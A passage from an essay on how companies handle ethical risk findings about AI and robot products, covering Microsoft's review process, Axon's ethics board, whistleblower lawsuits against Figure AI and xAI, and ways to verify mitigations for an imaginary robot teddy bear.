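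A reader of the public register would have learned much less. The entry, last changed in September 2025, correctly lists Smart Check as out of use. But it still includes the city's claims from before the pilot that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it judges applications better than staff do.

### Are published cases typical?

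These projects are probably not typical. PfleKoRo was a research project whose members were expected to publish, and the disinfection robot's assessors wrote an academic paper about their method. Amsterdam had spent years trying to be fair and, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains, was confident that it had succeeded when it opened its records. Rotterdam used a similar model, but Lighthouse Reports spent two years trying to get it with its code and data, according to *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it*, and the city admitted that it had never tested the model for bias against vulnerable groups.

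This selection can badly distort the picture. Suppose that 100 companies assess their products and 20 of them act on most of the findings. Half of those 20 publish, but only one in 20 of the other 80 do. A reader would then find 14 published cases, 10 of them (71%) from companies that acted on most of the findings, although only 20% of all the companies did. These numbers are invented, but the same kind of distortion occurs whenever companies are more willing to publish good results.

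Journalists' choice of cases is skewed the other way, since they usually look for harm. Ordinary products fall between the careful projects and the scandals, such as a talking toy whose maker held two meetings about ethics, changed a few things and wrote nothing for outsiders. The three cases are a poor guide to such products, because two had public or academic backing and the third was being tested in a hospital, where staff are used to strict safety rules.

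The published cases are still good evidence of what is possible. PfleKoRo shows that a team can put ethical findings into the same list as its engineering requirements, and Amsterdam shows that an outsider can test a sensitive system without seeing anyone's personal file. The gaps in these cases are also more telling than gaps in a random sample would be, because if teams willing to publish don't show which measures they carried out, less open teams probably don't keep better records.

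Amsterdam's case is less affected by selective publication than the other two in one way. The city handed over its records in early 2023, before the pilot began, and kept cooperating after the results turned out badly. A company that waits for the results before deciding whether to publish can leave out the failures without outsiders knowing there was anything to publish.

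## Who decides inside a company what is done with a finding?

Amsterdam stopped its welfare model because the official in charge had the authority to do so. The Participation Council had wanted it stopped much earlier, but could only advise. Similarly, in companies, the people who find a risk often can't delay a launch themselves, and as a result many findings are not acted on.

### From finding to decision

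Suppose a designer at a toy company writes down that a child may believe the company's talking bear loves her. The finding needs an owner, who must get it dealt with and answer for it if nothing happens. The chatbot's manager is the obvious choice, because they can change what the bear says, but they probably also have a launch date to meet. A safety specialist with no authority over the chatbot could only ask for changes.

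Someone must then decide whether the bear can go on sale before the change is ready. In some companies a reviewer can hold a product back, while in others the reviewer objects and a manager decides. Someone must also accept the residual risk on the company's behalf. That person should be senior enough to approve spending on a redesign, because otherwise they have little choice but to accept the risk.

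The decision may be recorded in the assessment, the minutes of a launch meeting, a task tracker or an email, or not recorded at all. The German nursing robot team put its ethical measures in the engineers' own list of requirements, where the people building the robot would see them. If a company keeps its findings in an ethics document and its decisions in meeting minutes, anyone checking later needs both and has to know that the minutes exist. In a firm of six people, one founder may record the finding, be responsible for it and accept the risk, which makes decisions quick but leaves nobody to object.

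### What people who do this work report

Four interview studies describe how companies handle findings in practice. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations. They found that companies mostly paid attention to a risk after bad press or other outside pressure. Companies face no such pressure over a finding that nobody outside knows about.

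For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. Their companies' policies had little connection with what the product teams did. The workers struggled to get attention for ethics when everyone else was working towards a launch, and they had trouble expressing ethical progress in the metrics their companies used to set goals. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they depended on. If the chatbot's manager moves to another team, for example, there may be no one responsible for the finding about the bear, even though nobody decided to drop it.

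Engineers outside ethics teams have similar trouble. For *It's About Power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners and interviewed 21, on five continents. The practitioners' concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Even engineers in a fairly strong position often couldn't get a concern resolved, partly because of their employers' incentives and partly because they couldn't risk losing their jobs. Widder and colleagues conclude that helping people spot ethical problems isn't enough if they have no power to act on them. Most of the toolkits described earlier only help people spot problems.

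The most recent of the four, *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible AI Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024), is somewhat more encouraging. It draws on interviews with 17 technical staff in companies, governments, universities and non-profits, and concludes that internal review boards were among the more effective arrangements, especially where leaders supported them and where they fitted into checks the organisation already had to carry out. Money was the greatest obstacle. The most developed systems were in finance and health.

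These studies are small and include only people who agreed to talk. People whose companies ignored their advice may have been more willing to do so. Interviewees also know what happened to their findings better than they know why. Still, the four groups of researchers asked different people different questions, and all found that spotting a risk was easier than getting the organisation to act on it.

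### Microsoft's review of sensitive uses

Microsoft has published an unusual amount about its internal reviews. Its 2023 paper *Governing AI* sets out the chain of responsibility. Leaders appoint "Responsible AI Champions" within product, engineering and sales teams to spot problems and advise on mitigations, and an Office of Responsible AI coordinates their work. Above the Office is a Responsible AI Council, chaired by the company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. A committee of the board of directors oversees the whole programme. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, the Council holds quarterly oversight meetings and consists of corporate vice presidents from all parts of the business, including sales, so some of the people overseeing the programme also have products to sell.

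Microsoft's riskier products go through an additional review called Sensitive Uses. Employees must report a project if its foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. A talking bear would probably need to be reported because of the risk of psychological injury. Microsoft also has a new policy on social and emotional interactions with AI. It requires teams to use techniques that prevent human-like behaviour and to help users avoid "emotional entanglement", with stronger safeguards for young people. Gabbo, the talking toy in Cambridge's study, presented a similar hazard to the children who took part.

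The review ends with requirements for the project, which often go beyond the company's general rules. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) gives the example of Smart Impression, which drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report. The main worry was that a summary might not match the findings. To meet the reviewers' requirements, the product team left the feature off by default, added a message telling the radiologist to check the draft, and kept the draft out of the patient's record until the radiologist signs it off. A hospital could check each of these measures by trying the software, but it would be harder to find out whether tired radiologists read the drafts before signing.

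The programme has grown quickly. Microsoft's 2024 *Responsible AI Transparency Report* reported over 900 Sensitive Uses submissions since 2019, including 300 in 2023. By June 2026 the total had passed 1,900, with more than 450 in the preceding 12 months. Over 30% of the latest cases concerned AI agents and related kinds of autonomy, and nearly 30% concerned systems built for particular customers.

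Microsoft has a separate pre-release process for generative AI in general. It handled more than 1,300 cases in 2024 and nearly 2,500 in the year to June 2026, or about ten every working day. To keep up, Microsoft now has employees answer a few factual questions about a product, and software then selects the requirements that apply. This is a reasonable way to avoid treating a spelling assistant like a medical device. But the selection depends heavily on those few answers, much as in Canada's questionnaire, and the employees who give them may want to ship the product. Microsoft has added quality checks on the process, presumably for this reason.

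These figures count cases but leave out their outcomes, so a review that demanded nothing counts the same as one that stopped a product. In 2024, senior experts at Microsoft could set further requirements before a launch, and when they found gaps, they and the product's leaders would "agree on further mitigations". Presumably they usually did agree, but it is hard to tell from the company's descriptions whose view prevailed when they didn't.

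Decisions to accept residual risk are similar. Before releasing the image generator MAI-Image-1, a Microsoft team made its filters stricter to reduce the chance of pictures showing children in worrying situations, and accepted that the filters would also block some harmless pictures. For the next version, the team reviewed more than 2,000 images by hand, found a very small number that might be harmful, judged the risk low and kept the existing safeguards. Both decisions sound sensible, and Microsoft explains them at some length, but it does not name the person or committee that accepted the remaining risk.

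### When Microsoft said no

Microsoft turned down a Californian police department that wanted live face recognition in body-worn and dashboard cameras, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. Microsoft called this use "premature" and says its Sensitive Uses process helped it conclude that the technology needed public debate and new laws. Brad Smith had made the refusal public in 2019 at an event at Stanford University. According to SiliconANGLE (2019), Smith said that the police wanted to scan the face of anyone they pulled over, and the company feared that software trained mostly on white men would lead officers to question too many women and people from minorities.

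The story is believable because the company gave up money by refusing a customer. But the company's senior management chose to tell it, and outsiders could not have discovered the refusal on their own because there was no product to examine.

The withdrawal of emotion recognition in June 2022 was easier to see. Azure Face, a service that other companies build into their software, had a feature that was meant to infer people's emotions from their faces. Microsoft (2022) announced that it would retire this feature, along with those that estimated gender, age, smile, hair and makeup. Experts inside and outside the company had pointed out that scientists do not agree on what "emotions" are, that inferences from faces may not hold across regions and demographic groups, and that the technology raised privacy concerns. In the terms of an ethical risk assessment, the finding was that the feature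 might not work as intended, and the mitigation was to remove it.

Microsoft removed the features gradually and only in part. New customers lost access immediately, but existing customers could use the features until 30 June 2023, according to Engadget's *Microsoft will phase out facial recognition AI that could detect emotions*. Microsoft also kept the technology for controlled use in accessibility tools. Researchers who study emotion recognition noted in Emotional AI's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* that the withdrawal applied only to Azure Face. For other systems that infer emotions, Microsoft promised only careful analysis, which the researchers considered much weaker.

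The case shows that someone at Microsoft had the authority to withdraw a product that customers were using, which is harder than delaying one that nobody has bought yet. A developer could confirm the withdrawal by asking the service for an emotion score. But the announcement doesn't show when staff first raised the problem, so Microsoft may have taken months or years to act on the finding.

The same announcement describes a finding from outside the company. In March 2020 an academic study found that speech recognition across the industry made nearly twice as many errors for some Black speakers as for white ones. Microsoft admitted that its own testing before release had not covered the diversity of speech well enough. It then hired a sociolinguist and set out to collect more varied data. This fits the pattern Rakova and colleagues found, in which companies act after someone else has published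 the problem.

### Axon's ethics board

Axon makes police body cameras and Tasers, which are electric stun weapons. It had an AI ethics board of about a dozen academics, lawyers, activists and former law enforcement officials. The board was advisory, so the company could ignore it and sometimes did.

According to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), Axon's ethics board spent more than a year considering a drone armed with a Taser. In spring 2022 it voted 8–4 against a small pilot in which police would have used the drone only where it might save an officer from having to fire a gun. The members thought Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls a responsible pilot would need. They had begun to write a public report explaining their reasons.

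On 2 June 2022, a few weeks after the vote, Axon announced a much larger plan. After mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, it aimed to place Taser drones in schools and other public places, where AI-powered surveillance would activate them. The board had never considered drones as an answer to mass shootings. Nine members wrote in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that before the announcement they had pleaded with the company to pull back, and that it had bypassed its commitment to consult them.

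The nine resigned on 6 June. Axon paused the project the same day, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). Smith said the announcement was meant to "initiate a conversation", and that the discussion had given the company a deeper appreciation of the issues.

Only eight members had voted against the pilot, so at least one of the nine who resigned had not. For that person, the scale of the new plan or the way Axon announced it must have mattered more than the original question. The board's vote hadn't stopped the company from going further, but the project was on hold within hours of the resignations becoming public. The resignations may not have been the only cause, because others were also criticizing the plan. If they did work, it was by embarrassing the company, which a board can do only once. Axon later bought a maker of military drones,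 but that doesn't mean it revived the Taser drone.

The board had been more successful when the company agreed with it. In 2019 its first report advised that face recognition was not reliable enough for body cameras. Smith accepted this, saying that "current face matching technology raises serious ethical concerns" (Malwarebytes, *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams*, 2025), and Axon left the technology out of its products. The departing members also credited the board with the withdrawal of a tool for collecting social media data.

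Six years later Axon returned to face recognition. In December 2025 the police in Edmonton, Canada, announced a trial of Axon body cameras that can recognise faces. Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) describes it as a limited test of whether the technology works. The cameras check people who come within about four feet of an officer against a list of 6,341 people the police have already flagged. A separate list has 724 people wanted on serious warrants. According to Police1, about 50 officers wear the cameras and are not told about matches, which staff later check for accuracy at the station. The police and Axon say they delete images that match nobody.

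Axon could defend changing its mind. The 2019 advice rested largely on the quality of the technology, which may have improved. A trial in which officers can't act on a match is a fairly careful way to test whether it has. Amsterdam tested its model in much the same way before the live pilot. Smith called Axon's trial "early-stage field research" and not a product launch.

However, the people walking past the officers had not agreed to take part. Alberta's privacy commissioner objected that the police had failed to get approval for the trial (Biometric Update, *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*). In an Associated Press story carried by the Daily Herald, Barry Friedman, who chaired the ethics board in 2019, said Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing and expert vetting.

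A company can reverse a decision not to build something. Someone with a list of Axon's findings in 2020 could have correctly marked face recognition as dealt with at the time. To reopen the question properly, Axon would need to show which of the board's objections no longer applied. Better accuracy would answer the objection that the software picks out the wrong people, but it would not reduce the loss of privacy and might increase it, because cameras would correctly recognise more people.

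Outsiders know about the drone vote because the board members were free to publish it. The members also had careers elsewhere, so when they resigned they lost influence but not their livelihood. An employee who wants to tell the public about a similar vote is in a much weaker position.

### Figure AI's head of product safety

Figure AI makes humanoid robots, which it hopes to sell for work and eventually for the home. On 21 November 2025 its former head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, sued the company in federal court in California. Both sides agree that Figure dismissed him in September 2025, but they dispute the reason.

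Gruendel alleges that he warned Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, and its chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, that the company's robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. His lawsuit also describes a malfunction in which a robot cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. His lawyers say Figure fired him days after he made his "most direct and documented safety complaints", according to Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his allegation that Figure had rejected several of his proposals for reducing risks because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly.

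The complaint's allegation most relevant to follow-up is that Figure showed prospective investors a detailed safety roadmap and weakened it after a major funding round, according to Particle.news' *Figure AI Faces Whistleblower Lawsuit Alleging Dangerous Robots and Retaliatory Firing*. Investors valued the company at $39 billion in September 2025, about 15 times its value in early 2024.

Figure denies the claims. It says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and will fight the suit, according to AllMind. Gruendel is asking for damages and a jury trial. No court had tested either side's version when these accounts appeared, in the days after he filed the suit.

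If Gruendel is right, Figure's head of product safety could propose measures but could not make the company adopt them or hold back a robot that lacked them. An outsider would have learned very little about his authority from his title. Investors would also have relied on a plan that the company then changed. Plans can change for good reasons. For example, a robot that works behind a factory fence doesn't need all the safeguards of one that works in a kitchen. The two versions of the plan, with their dates and the reasons for each cut, would help greatly to settle the matter.

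If Figure is right, it dismissed an employee who did his job badly and had also raised concerns. The two accounts could both be partly true, because someone can perform poorly and still be correct about the strength of a robot's arm. The timing is suspicious, but it can't settle the question, because a worker who expects to lose his job has a reason to put his complaints in writing.

An engineer can measure one part of the dispute, how hard the robot's arm hits, without knowing who said what to whom. This is an advantage of physical hazards. If Gruendel had instead warned that lonely customers would fall in love with the robot, a bench test could not have checked the warning.

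### How much can an employee's account show?

In a suit similar to Gruendel's, filed in a California state court in June 2026, a former engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI alleged that it had fired him for raising concerns about its chatbot, Grok. This account, like Gruendel's, comes from only one side. According to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*, his concerns covered safety, discriminatory bias and other risks. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he now heads a think tank on AI safety.

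Employees can supply evidence that product testing cannot, such as a colleague's warning, the reply to it and the name of the person who decided. The best disclosures include dated documents that other people can check. Even without documents, a disclosure helps others decide what to ask for.

An employee also sees only part of the company. A safety engineer whose proposal is dropped may not know that another team solved the problem differently, or that the chief executive had received legal advice on it. A former employee suing for damages has an interest in making the company look bad, and the company has an interest in portraying him as incompetent.

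Gruendel's lawsuit may not establish whether Figure's robots are dangerous, the question outsiders care about most, because a suit over a dismissal is about the employer's reasons for it. The jury could decide that Figure punished him for complaining without deciding whether the robots are dangerous, or find that the dismissal was fair even if they are. Many such cases end in a private settlement, after which the public learns nothing more.

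A lack of public complaints from employees is poor evidence that companies act on serious findings. Suppose that 50 companies have each ignored one, that four employees at each company know, and that each employee has a 2% chance of ever speaking out in public. The chance that at least one of the four speaks out is about 8%, so the public would hear about roughly four of the 50 cases. These numbers are invented, but the real chance of speaking out is surely small when an employee can lose a job and a career by doing so.

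Internal channels are less risky. Microsoft lets employees report possible AI incidents anonymously, and over the past year it has revised its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI. Employees can use such a channel to take a finding past a manager who is ignoring it, but anonymity offers little protection when only a few people knew about the problem. The channel is also less useful to outsiders, who don't see the reports.

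### Should management have the last word?

Managers at Axon, and by Gruendel's account at Figure, overrode people whose job was to warn them. There are good reasons to leave the final decision with management, although these cases might suggest giving ethics reviewers a veto.

Managers have to answer to customers, courts and owners for what the company sells, while a member of an advisory board usually doesn't. Managers can also weigh a product's benefits, which RoboTed's assessment left out. A reviewer with a veto has less reason to weigh benefits, because people will blame the reviewer for approving a harmful product, but few will hear about a useful one the reviewer blocked. Four members of Axon's board were willing to allow the pilot, which was meant to save people whom the police would otherwise have shot.

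Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose a company reviews 100 products, 10 of which have a serious flaw. The reviewers catch eight of the 10 but also object to 18 of the 90 sound products. If they had a veto, 18 of the 26 products they blocked (69%) would be sound. An error rate like this is quite plausible, given how poorly the three psychiatrists in the study of chatbot replies agreed on severity.

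Whether the veto is worth having then depends on how much harm a flawed product does. If it does ten times as much harm as a sound one does good, blocking all 26 is clearly right, since it prevents 80 units of harm and loses 18 units of benefit. If the harm and the benefit are about equal, the company would do better to release them all. The case for a veto is therefore fairly strong for a robot that might fracture someone's skull, and weaker for a bear that is a little too affectionate. Product teams who fear a veto might also describe their products vaguely or consult the reviewers as late as possible, and the company would then find fewer risks.

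The main argument against letting managers decide is that they gain from a launch. They may honestly underestimate a risk when a funding round or a bonus depends on it, and the children who use a talking bear have no part in the decision. One compromise is to let reviewers delay a release but not cancel it. A senior manager could overrule them, but only in writing, with a name and reasons, and the most serious cases would go to the board of directors. Management would still make the final decision, and the people who found the risk would know that somebody had read their finding. A company can adopt such a rule itself, or a regulator can require written reviews, as the US authorities did for Meta's products.

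A written override lets a later reader tell whether management knowingly accepted a risk or was never told about it, though it doesn't make the decision right. Under a rule requiring written overrides, Rick Smith would have had to explain, before the announcement, why Axon was proposing armed drones for schools when its ethics board had just advised against a much smaller trial.

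## What evidence would show that a risk had been dealt with?

When a company says it acted on a finding, it may mean that someone wrote the finding down, that a manager chose a measure, or that engineers built that measure. Getting from a finding to lasting protection takes six steps, and each needs its own evidence because it can fail even if all the earlier ones succeeded.

| Step | Evidence that it happened | Who could have the evidence |
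|---|---|---|
| Someone recorded the finding | A dated entry with the assessors' names | The maker |
| Someone chose a mitigation | A specific requirement with an owner and a deadline | The maker |
| Engineers built it | The change to the design or code, and a test result | The maker and its contractors |
| It is in the version people use | An examination of a toy from a shop, and of the software running on the servers | Anyone for the toy, but only the maker and its contractors for the servers |
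| It reduces the harm | A comparison of children with and without the measure | Researchers, or a maker that pays for a study |
| It survives later updates | The same tests, repeated after every change | The maker, or an outsider who keeps testing |

Small losses at each step add up. Suppose that assessors notice 100 risks and that 90% of them get through each of the six steps. The company records 90 risks and chooses a mitigation for 81, but only 53 end in protection that lasts. It could still report truthfully that it had chosen a mitigation for 90% of the risks on its list. (The 90% is invented.)

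The projects described earlier fell short at different steps. The German nursing robot's requirement about skin colour has no published test result, Amsterdam's correction for bias did not hold up in the live pilot, and Axon's decision against face recognition lasted six years.

### Checking five of RoboTed's mitigations

The measures that Winfield and Winkle proposed for RoboTed vary a great deal in how easily an outsider could check them.

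| Mitigation | What a buyer can check | What takes more than that |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the child-minding mode | Whether the parents' app still offers it | Whether the software could still do it |
| Limit play time | When the bear stops playing, and whether a child can restart it | Whether the child spends more time with her family |
| Avoid language that suggests feelings | A few conversations | Many repeated conversations, and more after each update |
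| Delete recordings at once | Almost nothing | Access to the maker's servers, backups and contractors |
| Use sustainable materials | Whether the bear contains obvious plastic | Suppliers' records |

The evidence needed depends on the finding. The assessors wanted to remove the child-minding function because parents might rely on it too much. If the app no longer offers it, parents can't rely on it, so checking the app is nearly enough. But checking the app shows very little about whether a stranger could listen in, because the bear still has its cameras and microphones. Someone would have to read the code or monitor what the bear sends over the network.

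The entry for play time says only to "explore" a function that makes the bear sleep, so the company could fulfil it by discussing the idea at one meeting. Winfield and Winkle don't say how long a child should play. If the entry said that the bear stops for an hour after 30 minutes of play and that a child can't wake it, a parent could check this with a clock. The parent still wouldn't know whether the limit helped, since a child might carry the sleeping bear around all day and ignore her brother just as much. To find out, researchers would have to watch families for weeks, preferably some with the limit and some without.

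For the language measure, Winfield and Winkle give "I like you" and "why are you sad?" as things the bear should never say. A tester could search for those phrases, but a bear that says "I missed you" would pass the search and still defeat the measure's purpose. A chatbot can also answer the same question differently each time, so a few good answers are weak evidence about the next one. And if the bear may not ask a child why she is sad, it may be less likely to find out that she needs help, so the measure could work as written and still leave her worse off.

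Deletion is the only one of the five measures whose entry mentions checking. The entry specifies "auditable measures", and according to the accompanying text, the maker should delete data immediately after using it. A company could argue that "using" the recordings includes training a later chatbot on them. To test deletion, an auditor could say a made-up phrase to the bear and later search the maker's systems for it. Finding the phrase would show that the measure had failed, but not finding it would be weaker evidence of success, because the maker decides which systems the auditor can search.

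Winfield and Winkle suggest a wooden skeleton instead of a plastic one. A buyer could cut the bear open and confirm that the skeleton is wood, but not that the wood came from a well-managed forest. Checking the source requires the supplier's certificates and purchase records that match the batch, and the maker may change suppliers from one year to the next.

### Linking a finding to a change

Aerospace engineers record where each requirement came from and which part of the design meets it. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) calls this traceability and recommends it for AI. A toy company could give the finding about play time a number and attach the same number to the requirement, the code for the timer, the test result and the software version that first included it. An auditor could then trace the finding to that software version, or the reverse, and see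 whether any step is missing.

Tracing a risk to the part of the product that addresses it is easier for a timer than for a chatbot. Nobody can point to the part of a language model that stops it from expressing affection, and retraining the model to fix one answer may change others. The evidence for that measure therefore has to include test results for a particular version of the model, and the tests have to be repeated when the model changes.

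Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, also set out a complete procedure for internal audits. Its five stages are scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. They illustrate it with a fictional company that has two clients. One wants a photo booth that detects smiles, and the other wants a tool that predicts child abuse. The audit finds that the smile detector works less well for some groups, and the auditors and engineers write a plan that might include more varied training data. The company might cancel the child abuse tool.

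The last stage also produces a design history file, an idea borrowed from medical devices, whose makers in the United States have had to keep such files by law. The file collects documents from the whole project so that someone can later reconstruct the main decisions. It would answer many of the questions in the table above that are left to the maker. But none of the five stages is for checking afterwards whether the engineers carried out the plan. The procedure also lets auditors write missing documents themselves. This helps the company, but documents written late are poor evidence of what anyone knew at the time. An auditor who relies on the file should check when each document was written.

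An assurance case adds an argument for why the evidence is enough. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, mention two established formats, Claims-Arguments-Evidence and Goal Structuring Notation. For RoboTed's recordings, the main claim might be that the maker keeps nothing a child says once the bear has answered her. To support it, the maker would have to show four things:

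- its own servers delete the audio
- its backups don't copy the audio first
- the contractor that runs the speech recognition keeps nothing
- engineers can't save conversations while they hunt for bugs

The evidence could be a search for a planted phrase, the backup settings, an inspection of the contracted speech company, and a list of who has access. A reader could then see if the maker had a contract with the speech company but had never inspected it, which would not be clear from a spreadsheet that only listed the risk as "done".

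A well-organised argument can still leave out a hazard. RoboTed's assessment had no entry for a chatbot that gives a child dangerous advice, so an assurance case based on it would have no claim about that hazard. The maker also chooses the claims, and people trying to show that a product is acceptable tend to look for evidence that it is. An outside reader therefore needs permission to add claims as well as to check the maker's.

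Safety-critical industries widely used assurance cases well before 2020. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that outsiders have begun to review AI developers' own risk assessments, but describes these reviews as early examples.

### Recording what the robot does

A log can show what a robot did in someone's home, whereas documents show what the company meant to build. An ethical black box keeps such a log, much as a flight recorder does for an aircraft. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a draft standard for one, with fields for sensor readings, movements, sound clips, camera images, the robot's replies, and its decisions and the reasons for them. Data flows only from the robot to the box, so that the box can't affect the robot's behaviour. When the box is full, it overwrites the oldest records.

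A robot's log could help investigators find out why an accident happened. In Winfield and colleagues' invented case of the elderly woman whose care robot failed to call for help, investigators learn from the log that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub that linked it to the home's sensors. It had repeatedly asked her aloud for help with the connection, but she probably didn't understand the problem. The investigators recommend a backup connection and alerts to an engineer. The log of the accident can't show whether the manufacturer followed those recommendations, so a later reader would need other evidence.

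For RoboTed, the most useful field would be the text of its replies, which an investigator could search for talk of feelings. But the draft makes this field optional, along with every other field for what the robot senses, does or decides, so a log could meet the draft while containing little more than a series of times. Each record also has a checksum, a short code calculated from its contents. This helps to detect accidental damage, but someone who deliberately altered a record could calculate a new checksum to match.

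In 2023 Winfield and Studley still described the black box as a draft specification. They pointed out that no agency is responsible for investigating robot accidents in private homes, so nobody would have the job of reading RoboTed's log, even if it were excellent.

IEEE 7001, a standard for how much an autonomous system and its makers reveal, also covers data recorders. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which has levels from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For investigators, level 2 is a log of what the robot sensed and did, and level 4 adds the reasons for its main decisions. IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* explains that the reasons matter because simple recorders in driverless cars had shown what went wrong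 but not why.

The levels for lawyers are the most relevant to follow-up. At level 2, the maker can provide an ethical risk assessment. At level 4, it keeps complete audit trails for its ethical risk assessments, quality management and ethical governance. Level 2 could let a lawyer confirm that someone had found the risk, but the lawyer would need something like level 4 to learn what happened next.

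Winfield and colleagues graded RoboTed, an imaginary robot bear, as an example and gave it level 2 for both lawyers and accident investigators. For the accident investigators' grade, they assumed that the maker had fitted the data recorder recommended in the ethical risk assessment. That assumption is harmless for an imaginary product, but an assessor grading a real one should ask to see the recorder.

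A product can comply with the draft standard by reaching level 1 for a single group, and for users level 1 is a manual. Winfield and colleagues therefore warn that it would be misleading to call a system "compliant" without listing its levels. IEEE published the finished standard in March 2022, and it is free to read, according to AI Standards Hub's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*. *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* reports an experiment that based a robot's explanations and gestures on the standard. This shows that researchers can apply it, but isn't evidence that manufacturers do.

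### Claims that someone could prove wrong

All these methods work better if the company has made a specific claim. In their 2020 paper, Brundage and colleagues call for verifiable claims, which they define as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear". Nobody could disprove a toy maker's statement that it takes children's privacy seriously. But if the company says that its servers delete every recording within 60 seconds of the bear's reply, finding a recording still there a day later would disprove the claim.

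"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" makes ten recommendations for helping outsiders check developers' claims about their AI systems, including audit trails, independent auditing and the sharing of incidents. It also acknowledges that some important claims can't be verified. The claim that a child is no lonelier than she would have been without her robot teddy bear may well be one of them.

Some of this has since happened. The AI Incident Database, a pilot project in 2020, had grown enough by 2026 for researchers to analyse its latest 300 incidents. Independent auditing has developed more slowly. The 2020 paper recommended a task force to work out how to conduct and fund audits. In January 2026 the paper's lead author, Miles Brundage, launched an institute to promote outside audits of the largest AI developers (Fortune, 2026). According to the 2026 paper published at the same time, the kind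 of auditing it proposes does not yet exist. Outside assessors mostly examine what a model can do, and comparatively few examine the company's mitigations. Outsiders may therefore test a developer's model several times without anyone checking what the developer did about the results.

### What gets in the way

Vague mitigations are the easiest obstacle to remove on paper, because adding a number, a date and a test to each entry takes a few minutes. Choosing the number is harder, because people may reasonably disagree about it. Raji and colleagues, for example, find no agreed answer to how close a system's error rates for different groups must be for the system to be acceptable. A vague entry also suits a manager who doesn't want to be shown to have missed a target.

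Trade secrecy is a greater obstacle for outsiders. Raji and colleagues note that external auditors can often see only a system's answers, because companies protect the training data and inner workings as trade secrets. Some of this secrecy is legitimate. A toy maker shouldn't have to publish its security settings, because they could help strangers break in. The usual solution is to let a few auditors see the material under a confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board, and in some cases to regulators, while publishing a shortened version, which means the public has to trust the auditor.

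A correct report can become wrong when the product is updated. According to the 2026 paper, AI companies often change their systems without letting outside assessors examine them again, and an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. The paper proposes that each conclusion should state the conditions under which it holds and should lapse when those conditions change. For RoboTed, a report might limit the language test's result to one version of the chatbot. Families would also need a way to see which version their bear was using, which the maker could easily provide in the app.

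A company can also prepare a special version for the test. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss this as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test. A toy tester can reduce this risk by buying the bear in a shop and using an ordinary account, as a family would. This is much harder for an auditor who works inside the company and depends on its staff for access.

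Assessors of AI systems often depend on the developer for money and access, and could lose both by writing a harsh report. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard, which auditors failed to prevent, to show what can happen when auditors earn most of their income from a few large clients. They want assessors to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and they want to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. These rules would help, but the company would still be the client. A levy on all toy makers to pay for randomly assigned assessors would remove more of the pressure to be lenient, though a small firm might struggle to afford it.

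### Would companies write less down?

A written finding can hurt the company that wrote it. If a child is harmed, the family's lawyer can use the assessment to show that the maker knew about the risk. A maker that never assessed the risk can say that it didn't know, although a court may decide that it should have. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues described a similar problem with reporting incidents. A company that reports one damages its own reputation, while its competitors also learn from what happened.

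One argument against publishing findings is that it could make designers less candid. If they expect parents, journalists and lawyers to read every entry, they may leave out the worrying ones, discuss them only in person, or word them so cautiously that the engineers miss the point. The public would get a tidy document, but the company would find fewer risks. We can only guess how often this would happen, but designers would have a reason to hold back, and an assessment depends on people raising awkward concerns early.

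Winfield and colleagues explain that in aviation, the information investigators collect after a major accident may be used only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or pursue legal claims. Airlines and other safety-critical organisations usually also keep internal safety reports out of disciplinary procedures. Hospitals in England report over two million safety incidents a year, so people will record many incidents in the right conditions, but this figure doesn't show which conditions matter most.

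If assessments of toys had the same protection, no court could see them, and a family whose child had been harmed might lose its best evidence that the maker had ignored a warning. A narrower rule could protect a designer who raises a concern, but not a company that knew about a serious risk and did nothing. It would also give the company a reason to act on its assessment.

RoboTed's maker could give an auditor the whole assessment but publish only the measures it had taken and their test results. Designers could then speculate freely about risks, and parents would still learn whether the bear deletes recordings. However, the maker could publish its nine successes and leave out the four risks it had not addressed. To prevent this, the auditor could publish the total number of findings and how many remained unresolved, without describing them.

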